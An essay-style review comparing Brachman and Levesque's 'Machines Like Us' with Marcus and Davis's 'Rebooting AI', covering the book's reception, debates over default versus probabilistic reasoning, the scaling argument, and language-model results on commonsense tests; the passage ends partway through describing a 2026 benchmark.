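# The reception of Brachman and Levesque's "Machines Like Us", and how it compares with "Rebooting AI"

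## What Machines Like Us argues and how it differs from Rebooting AI

*Machines Like Us: Toward AI with Common Sense* (MIT Press, May 2022) is a book about artificial intelligence by the computer scientists Ronald J. Brachman and Hector J. Levesque. They argue that a machine acting on its own in the world needs common sense, and that engineers can supply it by writing everyday knowledge down as symbols and having a program reason over them. Researchers call this approach knowledge representation. According to the computer scientist Henry Kautz's 2023 review of the book, it dominated AI until 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and the field turned to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

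Brachman and Levesque have worked together on knowledge representation since the early 1980s. When *Machines Like Us* came out, Brachman directed the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute in New York, after posts at Bell Labs, Yahoo and the US defence research agency DARPA. Levesque was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Three years earlier, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a similar case in *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. The four authors largely agree about what is wrong with AI. They differ on what common sense is and in how much of a design for it they offer.

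### From expertise to common sense

*Machines Like Us* begins its argument with AI's record. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, a short paper for the AAAI-22 conference, Brachman and Levesque (2021) observe that the field's greatest successes have come on narrow tasks such as playing Go, recognising faces and diagnosing infectious diseases. They call this expertise. Its weakness is brittleness, meaning that a system fails badly on cases just outside those its makers had in mind. Programmers met this problem in the 1980s with expert systems, which held the hand-written rules of human specialists, and Brachman and Levesque think that networks trained on examples have it too. Their criticism therefore also applies to much of symbolic AI, the tradition in which they made their careers.

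Brittleness matters little in a narrow domain. A program that only ever sees chessboards doesn't need common sense, Brachman and Levesque write in a passage of the book quoted in TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem*. A self-driving car on a public street does need it. Levesque likes to illustrate this with a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble, as Brachman explained in TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?* Almost nobody will ever see one, yet any driver would know at once that it is harmless and carry on. Each such oddity is too rare to count on finding in a training set, but there are so many kinds that a commuter meets one nearly every day. Brachman and Levesque therefore argue that "seeing and internalizing what has taken place in the past" will not prepare a machine for what comes next, however much of the past it takes in.

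Much of the argument depends on that step, which works only if a trained system is confined to cases that resemble its examples. If a network can learn general knowledge from its examples and apply it to unfamiliar cases like squirrels with thimbles, then the rarity of each event is no obstacle, and a machine might have common sense without anyone having written symbols for it. Brachman told TechTalks that he doubts this because he thinks trained networks pick up correlations and do not develop concepts.

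Machines Like Us argues that a machine needs common sense to fall back on when its expertise runs out. The book defines common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to achieve "ordinary, everyday, practical goals". This ability goes beyond having commonsense knowledge, such as whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear, because it requires applying that knowledge in time to decide what to do next.

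Because of this distinction, Brachman and Levesque disagree with most earlier work on the subject. The best-known project is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s and which has gathered millions of facts and rules, along with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning procedures. In the AAAI paper, Brachman and Levesque liken such systems to "fact calculators". A user enters some facts, presses a button and gets inferences out. When Lenat demonstrated inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, he chose the question and knew why the answer was of interest. The program had no goals of its own and no use for the conclusion. Brachman and Levesque similarly criticise the formal theories of physics, time and other minds that several researchers, including Davis, wrote out as axioms and illustrated piecemeal.

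They also argue that common sense comes into play when something unusual breaks a routine. Most of daily life is routine, and people brush their teeth or drive to work without thinking much about it. When something unusual happens, they first look for a quick, plausible explanation from past experience. Only if that fails do they turn to slow analysis, the sort used to plan a six-week trip. Common sense thus falls between the two modes of thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, the fast and automatic "System 1" and the slow and deliberate "System 2". Brachman and Levesque call it "reflexive thinking".

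Common sense gets a separate place because working everything out methodically would be too slow for traffic, and habits alone would give an agent nothing to go on when the squirrel appeared. There is less support for this from psychology. Brachman points to Kenneth Hammond, who described a "quasi-rationality" that mixes intuition and analysis, but Brachman and Levesque concede in the AAAI paper that psychologists have written surprisingly little about common sense in adults. It seems safest to treat the middle position as a design requirement for machines and as a tentative claim about people.

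### Knowledge as symbols

Brachman and Levesque propose building this ability on the knowledge representation hypothesis, according to which a machine would get common sense by computing over symbolic representations of everyday knowledge. They trace the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who hoped that people could one day reason about any subject by calculating with signs, as they already did in arithmetic. According to Kautz, such a system needs symbols that stand for things and the relations between them, rules for combining symbols into expressions that describe a state of affairs, and rules by which a program can derive new expressions mechanically. Formal logic, graphs and methods that reason with probabilities all meet this description.

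The representations come in two parts. A world model describes the present state of things, such as where the car is and what colour the light is. A conceptual model describes the kinds of things there can be and the properties they usually have. In the book's example of a birthday party, the conceptual model would record that people hold the party on or near the birthday, and that it usually includes games, a cake and a song. These are default rules, which apply unless known facts override them. If Sarah had her party a month late, the world model records the actual date, and the program can still assume there was a cake.

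Brachman and Levesque base such particulars on a very general inventory, which they call "a theory of everything". It contains physical things such as owls and lakes, non-physical things such as numbers and beliefs, points in time, and events that change the properties of things. They build on it with naive physics, the everyday understanding of objects, and naive psychology, the everyday understanding of what other people want and believe. Much of this looks too obvious to write down, but an ordinary computer program contains only the few categories its programmer needed.

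Part of the case for the hypothesis comes from how people behave. They can talk about what they know and what others believe, consider what would have happened in other circumstances, and learn about the world by reading strings of symbols. These abilities make sense if human minds work with symbolic representations, but they do not prove that machines need such representations to have common sense. For that claim, Brachman and Levesque rely on the lack of alternatives. They ask what alternative there is to their hypothesis for AI systems and answer "so far, none". They made that judgement some months before the release of ChatGPT, and new systems could overturn it. Brachman told TechTalks that the proposal was a hypothesis that later work might disprove. He also left open whether engineers should write the knowledge in by hand or find a way for a system to learn it.

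### The car at the stuck light

In the main example in "Machines Like Us", an owner sends a driverless car to pick up a grocery order, and the car comes to a traffic light stuck on red. Penguin Random House's description of the book says the car drives better than its owner but would sit there indefinitely, because avoiding obstacles, keeping to a lane and calculating a route don't help with this problem.

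A car with common sense would have a goal (the groceries), a plan (a route through this junction) and an expectation, drawn from its conceptual model, that red lights turn green before long. If the light is still red after five minutes, the expectation no longer matches the world model, and the program has to find an explanation. One possibility is that the signal has broken, as machines sometimes do. In that case, the car only has to change its plan slightly, by making a U-turn, going down a block and crossing at the next intersection.

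Now suppose a marching band is within earshot and the date is 4 July, the American Independence Day. The best explanation is then that the street is closed for a parade. Going down one block would probably fail, since a parade is likely to block the next intersection too. The program has to look for a route that does not cross the parade. If there is none, it has to change its goal and go to a different store of the same kind.

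In both cases the light has been red for five minutes, and the right action depends on why. Finding out why takes knowledge about machinery, public holidays, brass bands and shops, hardly any of which is knowledge about driving. *Machines Like Us* therefore argues that more driving expertise would not have helped. The example is a thought experiment, but the book supports it with algorithms. One set works upward from observations to an interpretation, and another works downward from a goal to a plan.

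In the last part of their argument, Brachman and Levesque say that people could trust an autonomous machine only if it has reasons for what it does and can take advice. By reasons they mean more than explanations. Levesque said in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* that a system's principles have to guide its behaviour, and that reciting the right ones when asked is not enough. A plausible account that engineers put together after an accident would not meet this standard, nor would a fluent justification from the machine itself if that justification had played no part in producing the action.

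Taking advice means changing behaviour correctly after being told something in plain words. Brachman gives the examples of telling a car that there is no right turn in this town, or that there is something quirky about this light. He complained that trained networks typically give users no way to do this. Brachman and Levesque argue that both requirements depend on common sense. A machine that does not know how lights normally behave cannot make use of being told that one is quirky. Brachman concludes that nobody should release a supposedly autonomous system into the world if it lacks common sense.

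### How *Rebooting AI* differs

The two pairs of authors belong to the same small circle. Levesque proposed the Winograd schema test in 2010, and Davis wrote most of its items in a month that summer, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history that Marcus co-wrote. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that was supposed to require everyday knowledge to resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. By the end of 2019, neural networks trained on text had scored above 90 per cent on the test.

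Even so, nobody appears to have published an extended comparison of the two books. Kautz cites *Rebooting AI* in a single sentence. The comparison below therefore relies on the books themselves and their authors' comments on them.

The two books largely agree on the diagnosis. Marcus and Davis call AI "narrow" and, like Brachman and Levesque, find this problem in both traditions of AI. In *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, Trujillo (2023) cites the pages where they argue that hand-coded systems fail because programmers cannot foresee every contingency, and that machine learning fails because it needs massive amounts of data and finds only correlations in them. Marcus and Davis focus mostly on deep learning, however, and MIT Technology Review summed up their book as an argument that AI's shortcomings are inherent to that technique. Brachman and Levesque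 blame expertise in general.

The books' examples also illustrate different problems. The car at the red light lacks a way of deciding what to do, while Marcus and Davis's example is about understanding a text. They use a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy*, which Nicholas Meverel retells in his review of their book. A boy asks a man whether he has lost his wallet, and the man slaps his pocket and shouts that he has. Many children could explain the slap by drawing on facts the story never mentions, such as that people can drop things without realising it. The programs of 2019 could not explain it because they lacked this kind of knowledge.

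The books' definitions of common sense differ in the same way. Marcus and Davis describe it as "knowledge that is commonly held" and "a rich understanding of the world", which makes it mainly a body of knowledge. Brachman and Levesque define it as an ability to act on knowledge. Cyc would have a fair amount of common sense by Marcus and Davis's definition but very little by Brachman and Levesque's. The gap is narrower in practice, because Marcus and Davis also want powerful reasoning. One of their examples in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* is a robot waiter that knows, without being told, not to hand a guest a broken wine glass. But they treat common sense as a stage on the way to what they call deep understanding, the ability to reason about cause and effect in a changing world. Brachman and Levesque want to keep common sense quick and shallow, with deeper analysis as a separate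 resource.

Brachman and Levesque claim to go further than Marcus and Davis on what to build. In the AAAI paper, they cite Marcus and Davis, among others, for showing that AI lacks common sense, then complain that recent calls for it offer "no real prescription for getting there". They do not single anyone out, and their list of people who had made the case includes Levesque himself, for a 2017 book.

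The complaint is largely fair as a judgement on *Rebooting AI*. The book's recipe is one passage at the end of the chapter on common sense. Under this recipe, developers would begin with systems that can represent time, space, causality, physical objects and people, embed these in an architecture open to every other kind of knowledge, add reasoning that copes with uncertain and incomplete information, connect the whole to perception and language, and finish with a learning system. Trujillo, who comes from philosophy and has quite different objections to the book, thought this read more like a "wish list".

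The complaint is less fair to Marcus's work as a whole. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, which the AAAI paper does not cite, gives a much fuller programme with four parts: a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models, meaning internal models of the things in a situation and how they relate. He argues for the hybrid architecture partly from a small experiment. A simple neural network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it typically returns 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is f(x) = x and applies it to any number. Marcus concludes that a robust system must be able to acquire and manipulate abstract knowledge of this kind, which simple networks do not do reliably outside their training range.

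That is a case for a type of machinery, but it falls well short of a design. *Machines Like Us* goes further towards one. According to the table of contents on Skillsoft, seven of its eleven main chapters deal with knowledge, how to represent and reason with it, and how to start implementing the result. An appendix sets out the language and the algorithms. *Rebooting AI*, according to Fishpond's listing, has one chapter of about thirty pages on common sense, after another on lessons from the human mind. The AAAI paper is much closer to *Rebooting AI* in this respect. It ends with a list of research questions, the first of which is what exactly common sense is.

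Learning plays a larger part in *Rebooting AI* than in *Machines Like Us*. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, a 2021 article by Marcus and Davis in Communications of the ACM, repeats the book's recipe, with its "keystone" of a system that learns like a child, from reading, watching, talking to people and handling things. They want some knowledge built in because they think children start with some, and they consider learning from a blank slate needlessly hard. Brachman accepts trained networks for perception, where he would never use logic to process pixels, but says it is unclear how far beyond perception they can go. He and Levesque agree that people learn most of their common sense from experience, but they leave the question of how a machine might do the same to the new science they call for.

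Some of these differences follow from each book's intended readers. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that they were writing for the general public, journalists, and decision-makers in government and industry as well as for AI researchers, and wanted to separate real accomplishments from hype. "Rebooting AI" was endorsed by the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the magician Penn Jillette as well as by scientists. The book is polemical, though Meverel found that Marcus and Davis criticise the field as "concerned friends" who hope it will succeed. Brachman and Levesque also write for lay readers and avoid logical notation for their sake, but they ask them to follow a representation scheme through several chapters. They explain their own proposal more than they attack a rival one.

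In *Rebooting AI*, which has trust in its subtitle, trust depends on common sense, good engineering practice, human values and government regulation. The two requirements in *Machines Like Us* concern only the machine. Marcus later moved closer to these requirements in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which lists sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is explanation, the ability to recount the reasoning behind any answer. Another is the ability to revise earlier beliefs when new information arrives, which a machine would need to take advice.

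In the same paper, Lenat and Marcus propose a neuro-symbolic system, one that combines language models, neural networks trained to predict text, with symbolic reasoning of the kind found in Cyc. Brachman told TechTalks that he agreed with much of the neuro-symbolic work but did not think any current system accounted for the difference between common sense and the slower reasoning behind mathematics and heavy planning. His remaining objection does seem to apply to Lenat and Marcus. They compare language models to Kahneman's System 1 and assign human knowledge and reasoning, including common sense, to System 2, with no separate place for quick, rough judgement in between. However, their sixteen capabilities include answering fast enough for the task and stopping in the middle of a problem to check whether the present tactic is working, and a car that could do both would at least notice that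 it had been waiting too long.

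## What reviewers and interviewers made of the book

Few people reviewed *Machines Like Us* at length. Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester wrote the fullest academic review, published in the journal Prometheus in August 2023. Kautz was sympathetic to the tradition behind the book. He thought it would be "a grave error" to conclude from the success of deep learning that fifty years of research on knowledge representation had revealed nothing about intelligence. He also noted that most AI students now learn little about that research.

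He called the book timely for two reasons, both of which depend on how networks performed in 2023. The first was that deep learning researchers were running into problems that the older field had long studied, such as which concepts a system needs to make sense of the world. He wrote that it was still a challenge to get a network even to discover that physical objects have general properties like size and colour. The second was that networks were unreliable. ChatGPT was the most powerful language system yet built, but it was easy to find cases where its answers were plausible and entirely wrong. Kautz cited *Rebooting AI* for a possible remedy, which is to base systems on explicit, validated representations of what they know and do not know.

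Kautz most valued the three chapters on what it means to represent knowledge and what kinds of knowledge there are. He wrote that almost nobody in deep learning had attempted a comparable inventory of the physical, mental and social worlds. He also thought the book "succeeds brilliantly" in making decades of research accessible to lay readers and younger AI researchers.

### Choosing between explanations

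Kautz objected mainly to the chapters on reasoning. He thought the chapters on knowledge were the best in the book, but found the reasoning algorithms "inadequate". This is awkward for Brachman and Levesque, who had criticised earlier projects such as Cyc for gathering knowledge and neglecting its use.

Brachman and Levesque consider two explanations for the stuck light, a broken signal and a parade, but there could also be a film crew ahead, or a sensor in the road that has failed to register the car. Any surprise has unlimited possible explanations, so a program needs a general and consistent way to pick the most likely one. Default rules do not provide this. *Borhan* (2023), which describes a program for reasoning with such rules, includes a standard example of the problem. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican.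 The rules therefore support opposite conclusions about whether he was a pacifist, and give no reason to prefer either.

An engineer can add a rule to break that tie, but Kautz argued that the additions would never end, because the right way to break a tie depends on the circumstances. A broken signal is usually a better explanation than a parade, but a parade is more plausible on 4 July with a band playing nearby. He wrote that AI researchers had long tried to handle uncertainty with defaults, and had failed because the number of rules "becomes astronomical".

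Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are ten possible explanations, which make 45 pairs, and five yes-or-no circumstances that might matter, such as whether it is a holiday and whether other drivers are turning round. The circumstances can combine in 32 ways, so there are 45 × 32 = 1,440 possible tie-breaks. A sixth circumstance doubles the total to 2,880. This is a worst case, because an engineer could rank the ten explanations with nine comparisons in each context, or 288 altogether, and many circumstances would leave the ranking unchanged. But if every circumstance can matter, the number still doubles with each one added.

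Kautz would use probabilities instead. Under Bayes' rule, a program multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the only two candidates are a broken signal, at 0.9, and a parade, at 0.1. The chance of hearing a band is 0.01 if the signal has broken and 0.5 if there is a parade. Once the car hears a band, the probability of a parade is

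(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85.

When a band is playing, a parade becomes a more likely explanation than a broken signal, though no one has written a rule for choosing between them in that case. With ten explanations and five circumstances, the program would need ten initial probabilities and fifty conditional ones. A sixth circumstance would add only ten more.

That saving assumes that the circumstances are independent once the explanation is fixed, which is not quite true even here. On 4 July there may well be a band nearby whether or not this street is closed. A program that counted the date and the band as separate evidence would be too confident about the parade. Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, deal with this by recording in a graph which facts bear directly on which others. According to Kautz, they also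 rely on a "maximum entropy assumption", which roughly means spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow. He describes it as a single, general default rule that replaces a great many specific ones.

Kautz did not think any of this refuted the book. It is unfair, he wrote, to criticise a book for what it does not try to do, and he considers Bayesian networks "a perfectly good knowledge representation" in Leibniz's sense. His objection therefore applies to the particular algorithms Brachman and Levesque chose, not to the knowledge representation hypothesis. They could attach probabilities to the rules in their conceptual model, but they would still need the model, because Bayes' rule only ranks the explanations it is given. The program would need another source for the facts that parades close streets and tend to have bands, and someone would have to supply the values 0.01 and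 0.5.

Combining probability with rich symbolic knowledge is also difficult. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a survey by researchers in the field, describes the more expressive probabilistic logics as "hopelessly undecidable", meaning that no procedure is guaranteed to answer every question in them. Researchers get workable systems by limiting what the language can express. The survey also gives some support to Kautz's view of default rules, since it lists as an open problem how to ensure that such reasoning reaches the right conclusions.

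Brachman and Levesque have a partial answer to Kautz's objection. In their AAAI paper, common sense is meant to be rough, with deeper analysis to fall back on. A car that wrongly assumes the signal is at fault will lose a few minutes, find the next crossing blocked as well, and then have much better evidence of a parade. This is a good reply when wrong guesses do little harm. However, Brachman told TechTarget that common sense matters most where a machine acts without human oversight and could cause harm. There, the machine needs some estimate of how likely it is to be wrong before it acts. A list of default rules does not provide one, so Kautz's objection is hardest to answer in the cases that matter most to the book.

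### The press

Journalists were more sympathetic and asked fewer technical questions. Ben Dickson, who reviewed the book for TechTalks in August 2022, thought it offered "a fresh perspective on potential areas of research" while "remaining in the realm of hypothesis". Brachman also called the proposal a hypothesis. The page of the bookseller Blue Cypress Books quotes the first half of Dickson's judgement but not the second.

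Dickson accepted that AI lacked common sense but treated the remedy as disputed. He acknowledged that larger networks kept improving and could sometimes do tasks they hadn't been trained for. He also referred to a body of research suggesting that more data and computing power only hid the underlying problems in a larger mass of numbers.

The praise from Forbes is harder to weigh because it circulates as a single sentence among the jacket quotations. That sentence calls the book "an excellent overview" for people who want to understand a part of intelligence that AI still lacks, but it gives no reasons and doesn't mention whether the proposal would work. The TechTarget quotation on the same list only summarises what Brachman and Levesque argue, so it isn't really praise.

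That summary comes from a TechTarget feature by Olivia Wisbey, who uses a robotaxi accident to show why the subject matters and quotes only the two authors. She does bring out some limits of the proposal, noting that people with different beliefs and ethics can react differently to the same event, and that subway stations need signs telling passengers not to retrieve things they drop on the track. Brachman called the book "a good start" and said that a robust system for the real world would take much more work.

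In the separate question-and-answer piece, Brachman extended the argument beyond cars to undersea exploration and to robots that search the rubble after an earthquake. Many of those robots are on tethers so that a person can see what they see and control them. He also said that everyday knowledge is hard to collect because people who are asked how they do something leave out whatever is too obvious to mention, such as that people breathe and that objects fall when dropped. He called the hours spent on Cyc "mind-boggling". The published interview includes no question about how long it would take to assemble the knowledge for his own proposal, or who would pay for it. *Current and Future Challenges* treats acquiring knowledge as one of the field's core problems, since knowledge in a usable form is unavailable for most domains and expensive to produce. It suggests that machine learning may become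 the main way of acquiring default rules, which would make the book's programme much less of an alternative to trained networks.

### How researchers have used the definition

Researchers have made more use of the book's definition of common sense than of its design. *Current and Future Challenges* adopts the definition word for word and credits Brachman and Levesque with their point about rare events. It comes from researchers in their own field, yet it is more cautious than the book. It reports that knowledge representation has produced no successful commonsense system of substantial breadth, despite Cyc.

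The survey is also more cautious than Brachman and Levesque about the knowledge representation hypothesis. It uses Brian Smith's earlier formulation, which holds that any intelligent machine will contain structures that an outside observer can read as statements of what the machine knows, and that these structures will help cause its behaviour. Brachman and Levesque see no alternative so far, but the survey notes that some researchers disagree and calls it an open question whether general intelligence has to be based on knowledge in this sense.

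Other researchers used the AAAI paper's definition to study language models. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, called it "ambitious" because it requires a model to act on everyday knowledge during everyday tasks. They accepted that as an end goal but tested only knowledge of obvious physical facts. Their main test had 320 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil and whether a mug can be mined. The 61 human participants averaged about 260 correct answers, and ChatGPT got 250 when asked the questions directly. It did much worse than the humans on size comparisons, with 13 out of 20 correct against their average of almost 19.

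Collier and colleagues then reversed some of the questions to see whether the models were only associating words. A model that answered yes when asked whether a missing wheel stops a car from running should not also answer yes when asked whether a car stops a missing wheel from running. ChatGPT failed this check about half the time on two relations, one of which was cause and effect. The results are evidence about early models' knowledge, but they do not measure common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it. A question about relative size, for instance, is very close to the wheelbarrow and grizzly bear example that Brachman and Levesque used to show what common sense is not.

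*ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* comes closer to the distinction Brachman and Levesque care about. Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) cite the AAAI paper only for what commonsense knowledge covers, but they tested separately whether ChatGPT had the knowledge and whether it could use it. One question was whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag. When asked what it needed to know to answer, ChatGPT listed five things, including how to tie a rubber band, but not that cans are hard and bags are soft.

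ChatGPT answered only 52 per cent of questions about time correctly, such as how long an event would plausibly last, although 86 per cent of its descriptions of the relevant knowledge were accurate. Giving it those descriptions did not reliably improve its answers. Bian and colleagues used a model from early 2023 and small samples, with twenty questions from most of the tests for this part of the work. Their results still support the claim that a system can have a great deal of everyday knowledge without being able to apply it.

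### Whether anyone has built the system

Kautz's review shows whether the book's argument is clear and whether it leaves out a necessary step, but showing whether the method works would take a running program. Kautz thought a "moderately proficient programmer" could turn the book's appendix into working code without much trouble. Nobody appears to have published a research paper describing such a program, though hobbyists may have written their own.

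Kautz's remark is about the algorithms, but most of the work would be in supplying the knowledge. A programmer who copied the book's facts about parades and traffic lights could presumably get a simulated car to the right shop, which would show that the algorithms run. Testing the book's main claim would mean presenting the program with surprises its programmer had not thought of, and the program would need much more everyday knowledge to have any chance of handling them.

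Parts of the approach have already worked on real machines in limited settings. Levesque and several colleagues developed Golog, a logic-based language for programming agents. According to the survey *Current and Future Challenges*, it controlled the high-level behaviour of Rhino, a robot that guided visitors around a museum in the 1990s. Researchers later added a way for Golog programs to monitor whether a plan was going as expected, which the car at the red light has to do first. The survey nevertheless concludes that the larger ambition of putting knowledge representation at the heart of robotics "has not yet been fully realised".

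There has been less practical progress on taking advice. A machine that learns that a particular light is quirky has to change some of its beliefs and keep the rest consistent. Researchers have studied this problem, called belief revision, for decades. The survey describes their work as almost entirely theoretical. It reports few prototypes, which usually do not scale well, and no standard problems for comparing them.

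## The argument for scaling and the test results of language models

While nobody was building the system described in *Machines Like Us*, language models became much better at answering questions about everyday life, without programmers writing in the answers. This progress is the main evidence for scaling, which means improving learned systems mainly by making them larger and using more data and computing power. If scaling is enough, much of Brachman and Levesque's programme is unnecessary, because a system would learn what it needs to know about parades and traffic lights during training.

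### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against hand-built knowledge is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on brute-force search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges and geometric shapes.

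Each time, Sutton found that built-in knowledge helped at first, progress levelled off, and a general method that could use more computing power then overtook the knowledge-based approach. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, while hand-built knowledge takes up researchers' time and complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He also named things researchers should stop trying to build in, including "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". This list is close to what Brachman and Levesque want to represent, and to the recipe in *Rebooting AI*. Sutton thinks the world is too complex for any such list, and would build in only methods that let a system discover these things for itself.

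No advocate of scaling appears to have responded to *Machines Like Us* by name. Brachman and Levesque had already answered the general argument for scaling with their point about rare events. In a passage quoted by TechTalks, they conclude that prediction from the past "won't cut it, no matter how brutish the brute force".

Brachman and Levesque could also have said that Sutton's historical examples don't cover their case. Chess and Go are closed worlds, where they agree that common sense adds nothing. Speech recognition and vision are perceptual tasks, which Brachman is happy to leave to trained networks. Extending Sutton's lesson to everyday judgement was therefore a well-informed guess in 2019. Language models have since made it much more than a guess, because people can ask them about almost anything.

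Sutton himself does not count language models as a clear success for his argument. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so they get no feedback in ordinary use on whether they were right. He agreed that they use massive computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

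Patel objected that a language model could hardly imitate so much text without some model of the world, and that further training had given these systems goals, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems. Sutton agreed that a system looking for a proof has a goal in some sense. But he thought mathematics was too different from the physical world, whose behaviour has to be learned by acting in it.

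Sutton's complaint about goals resembles Brachman and Levesque's complaint about "fact calculators". He cites John McCarthy, who founded their tradition with a 1958 paper on programs with common sense, for the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. But Brachman and Levesque would give the machine a conceptual model to start from, whereas Sutton would have it learn by trying things. By his reasoning, language models rely too much on human knowledge, and a hand-written conceptual model would rely on it even more.

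### The dispute over GPT-3's mistakes

Marcus and Davis tested the claims for scaling in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They wrote the openings of short stories and had GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, continue them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. In a third, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

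Marcus and Davis also showed that rewording a question could lead GPT-3 to the right answer. When they presented the juice problem as a choice between a safe and a dangerous mixture, after a long introduction, GPT-3 chose correctly. They did not accept this as evidence of hidden knowledge, because a user cannot tell in advance which wording will work. By their account, GPT-3 had the same kinds of weakness as GPT-2, despite having learned from a hundred times more data.

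The blogger Scott Alexander replied in June 2022, a month after *Machines Like Us* came out, with *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten that doesn't mention the book. He gave the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It passed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it four and a half. For the table prompt, it now suggested taking the legs off. In its answer to the lawyer prompt, the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but had prepared an apology for the judge.

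Alexander thought that in such disputes, a critic usually lists tasks that supposedly require real intelligence, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and the critic then finds slightly harder ones. He accepted that models might still lack something that people have, but argued that none of Marcus's examples had shown what it was.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that many of the examples no longer worked but denied that the general problems had gone away. He also reported that, as Davis had noticed, Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models got wrong and so could not have noticed any that the new model had started to fail.

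The flaw matters because these models answer partly at random. Suppose a model gets each of 100 prompts right half the time. It will fail about 50 of them, and if someone gives the same model those 50 again, it will pass about 25 and seem to have improved a great deal, even though it hasn't changed. When Davis went through the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, with some answers getting worse.

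Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus and Davis to win. By then, he and Marcus disagreed more about how to interpret the next model's mistakes than about how it would perform.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. According to a forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, it answered all fifteen of the earlier prompts correctly. Commenters pointed out that the prompts had been on the web for years and might have been in its training data, though one reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another argued that if some kinds of problem stay hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a test that they keep failing.

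That demand is fair, because a critic with unlimited tries will always find some mistake, and a defender can always point to earlier mistakes that newer models no longer make. Putting a fixed set of questions to successive models would leave both sides less free to pick examples that support their view.

### Results on tests of common sense

The Winograd schemas were meant to require everyday knowledge. According to the history by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, the best program in the only formal competition, in 2016, scored 58 per cent. By 2019, well before *Machines Like Us* appeared, networks trained on text had largely solved the schemas without being given axioms about objects such as trophies and suitcases. Either the networks had acquired everyday knowledge, or a program could pass the test without it. Davis and Marcus took the second view. In either case, the people who knew most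 about common sense in AI had badly misjudged what learning from text could do.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) cited *Machines Like Us* in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* and questioned whether tests of common sense should have an answer key. They used ratings that 2,046 Americans, recruited online, had given to 4,407 short statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 language models the same two questions. A model's score combined how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted what the majority thought.

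Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5 per cent of the participants. Larger models tended to score higher, by an average of 8.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but size left much of the variation unexplained. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, did about as well as GPT-4. The scores did not correlate significantly with which models people prefer to use.

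The result supports Brachman and Levesque less than it might appear to, because the test measures something quite different from their idea of common sense. One of the statements was "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus lost marks for disagreeing, though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. A sensible person could easily have answered the same way. Nearly all the models scored higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world, which are closer to what a car or a robot would need. Most of the models tested dated from 2024 or earlier, though GPT-5 was included.

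*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) came closer to the test that the commenter on GPT-4 had asked for. Its 100 questions fall into 20 categories, each built around a known weakness of language models. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or phone the provider.

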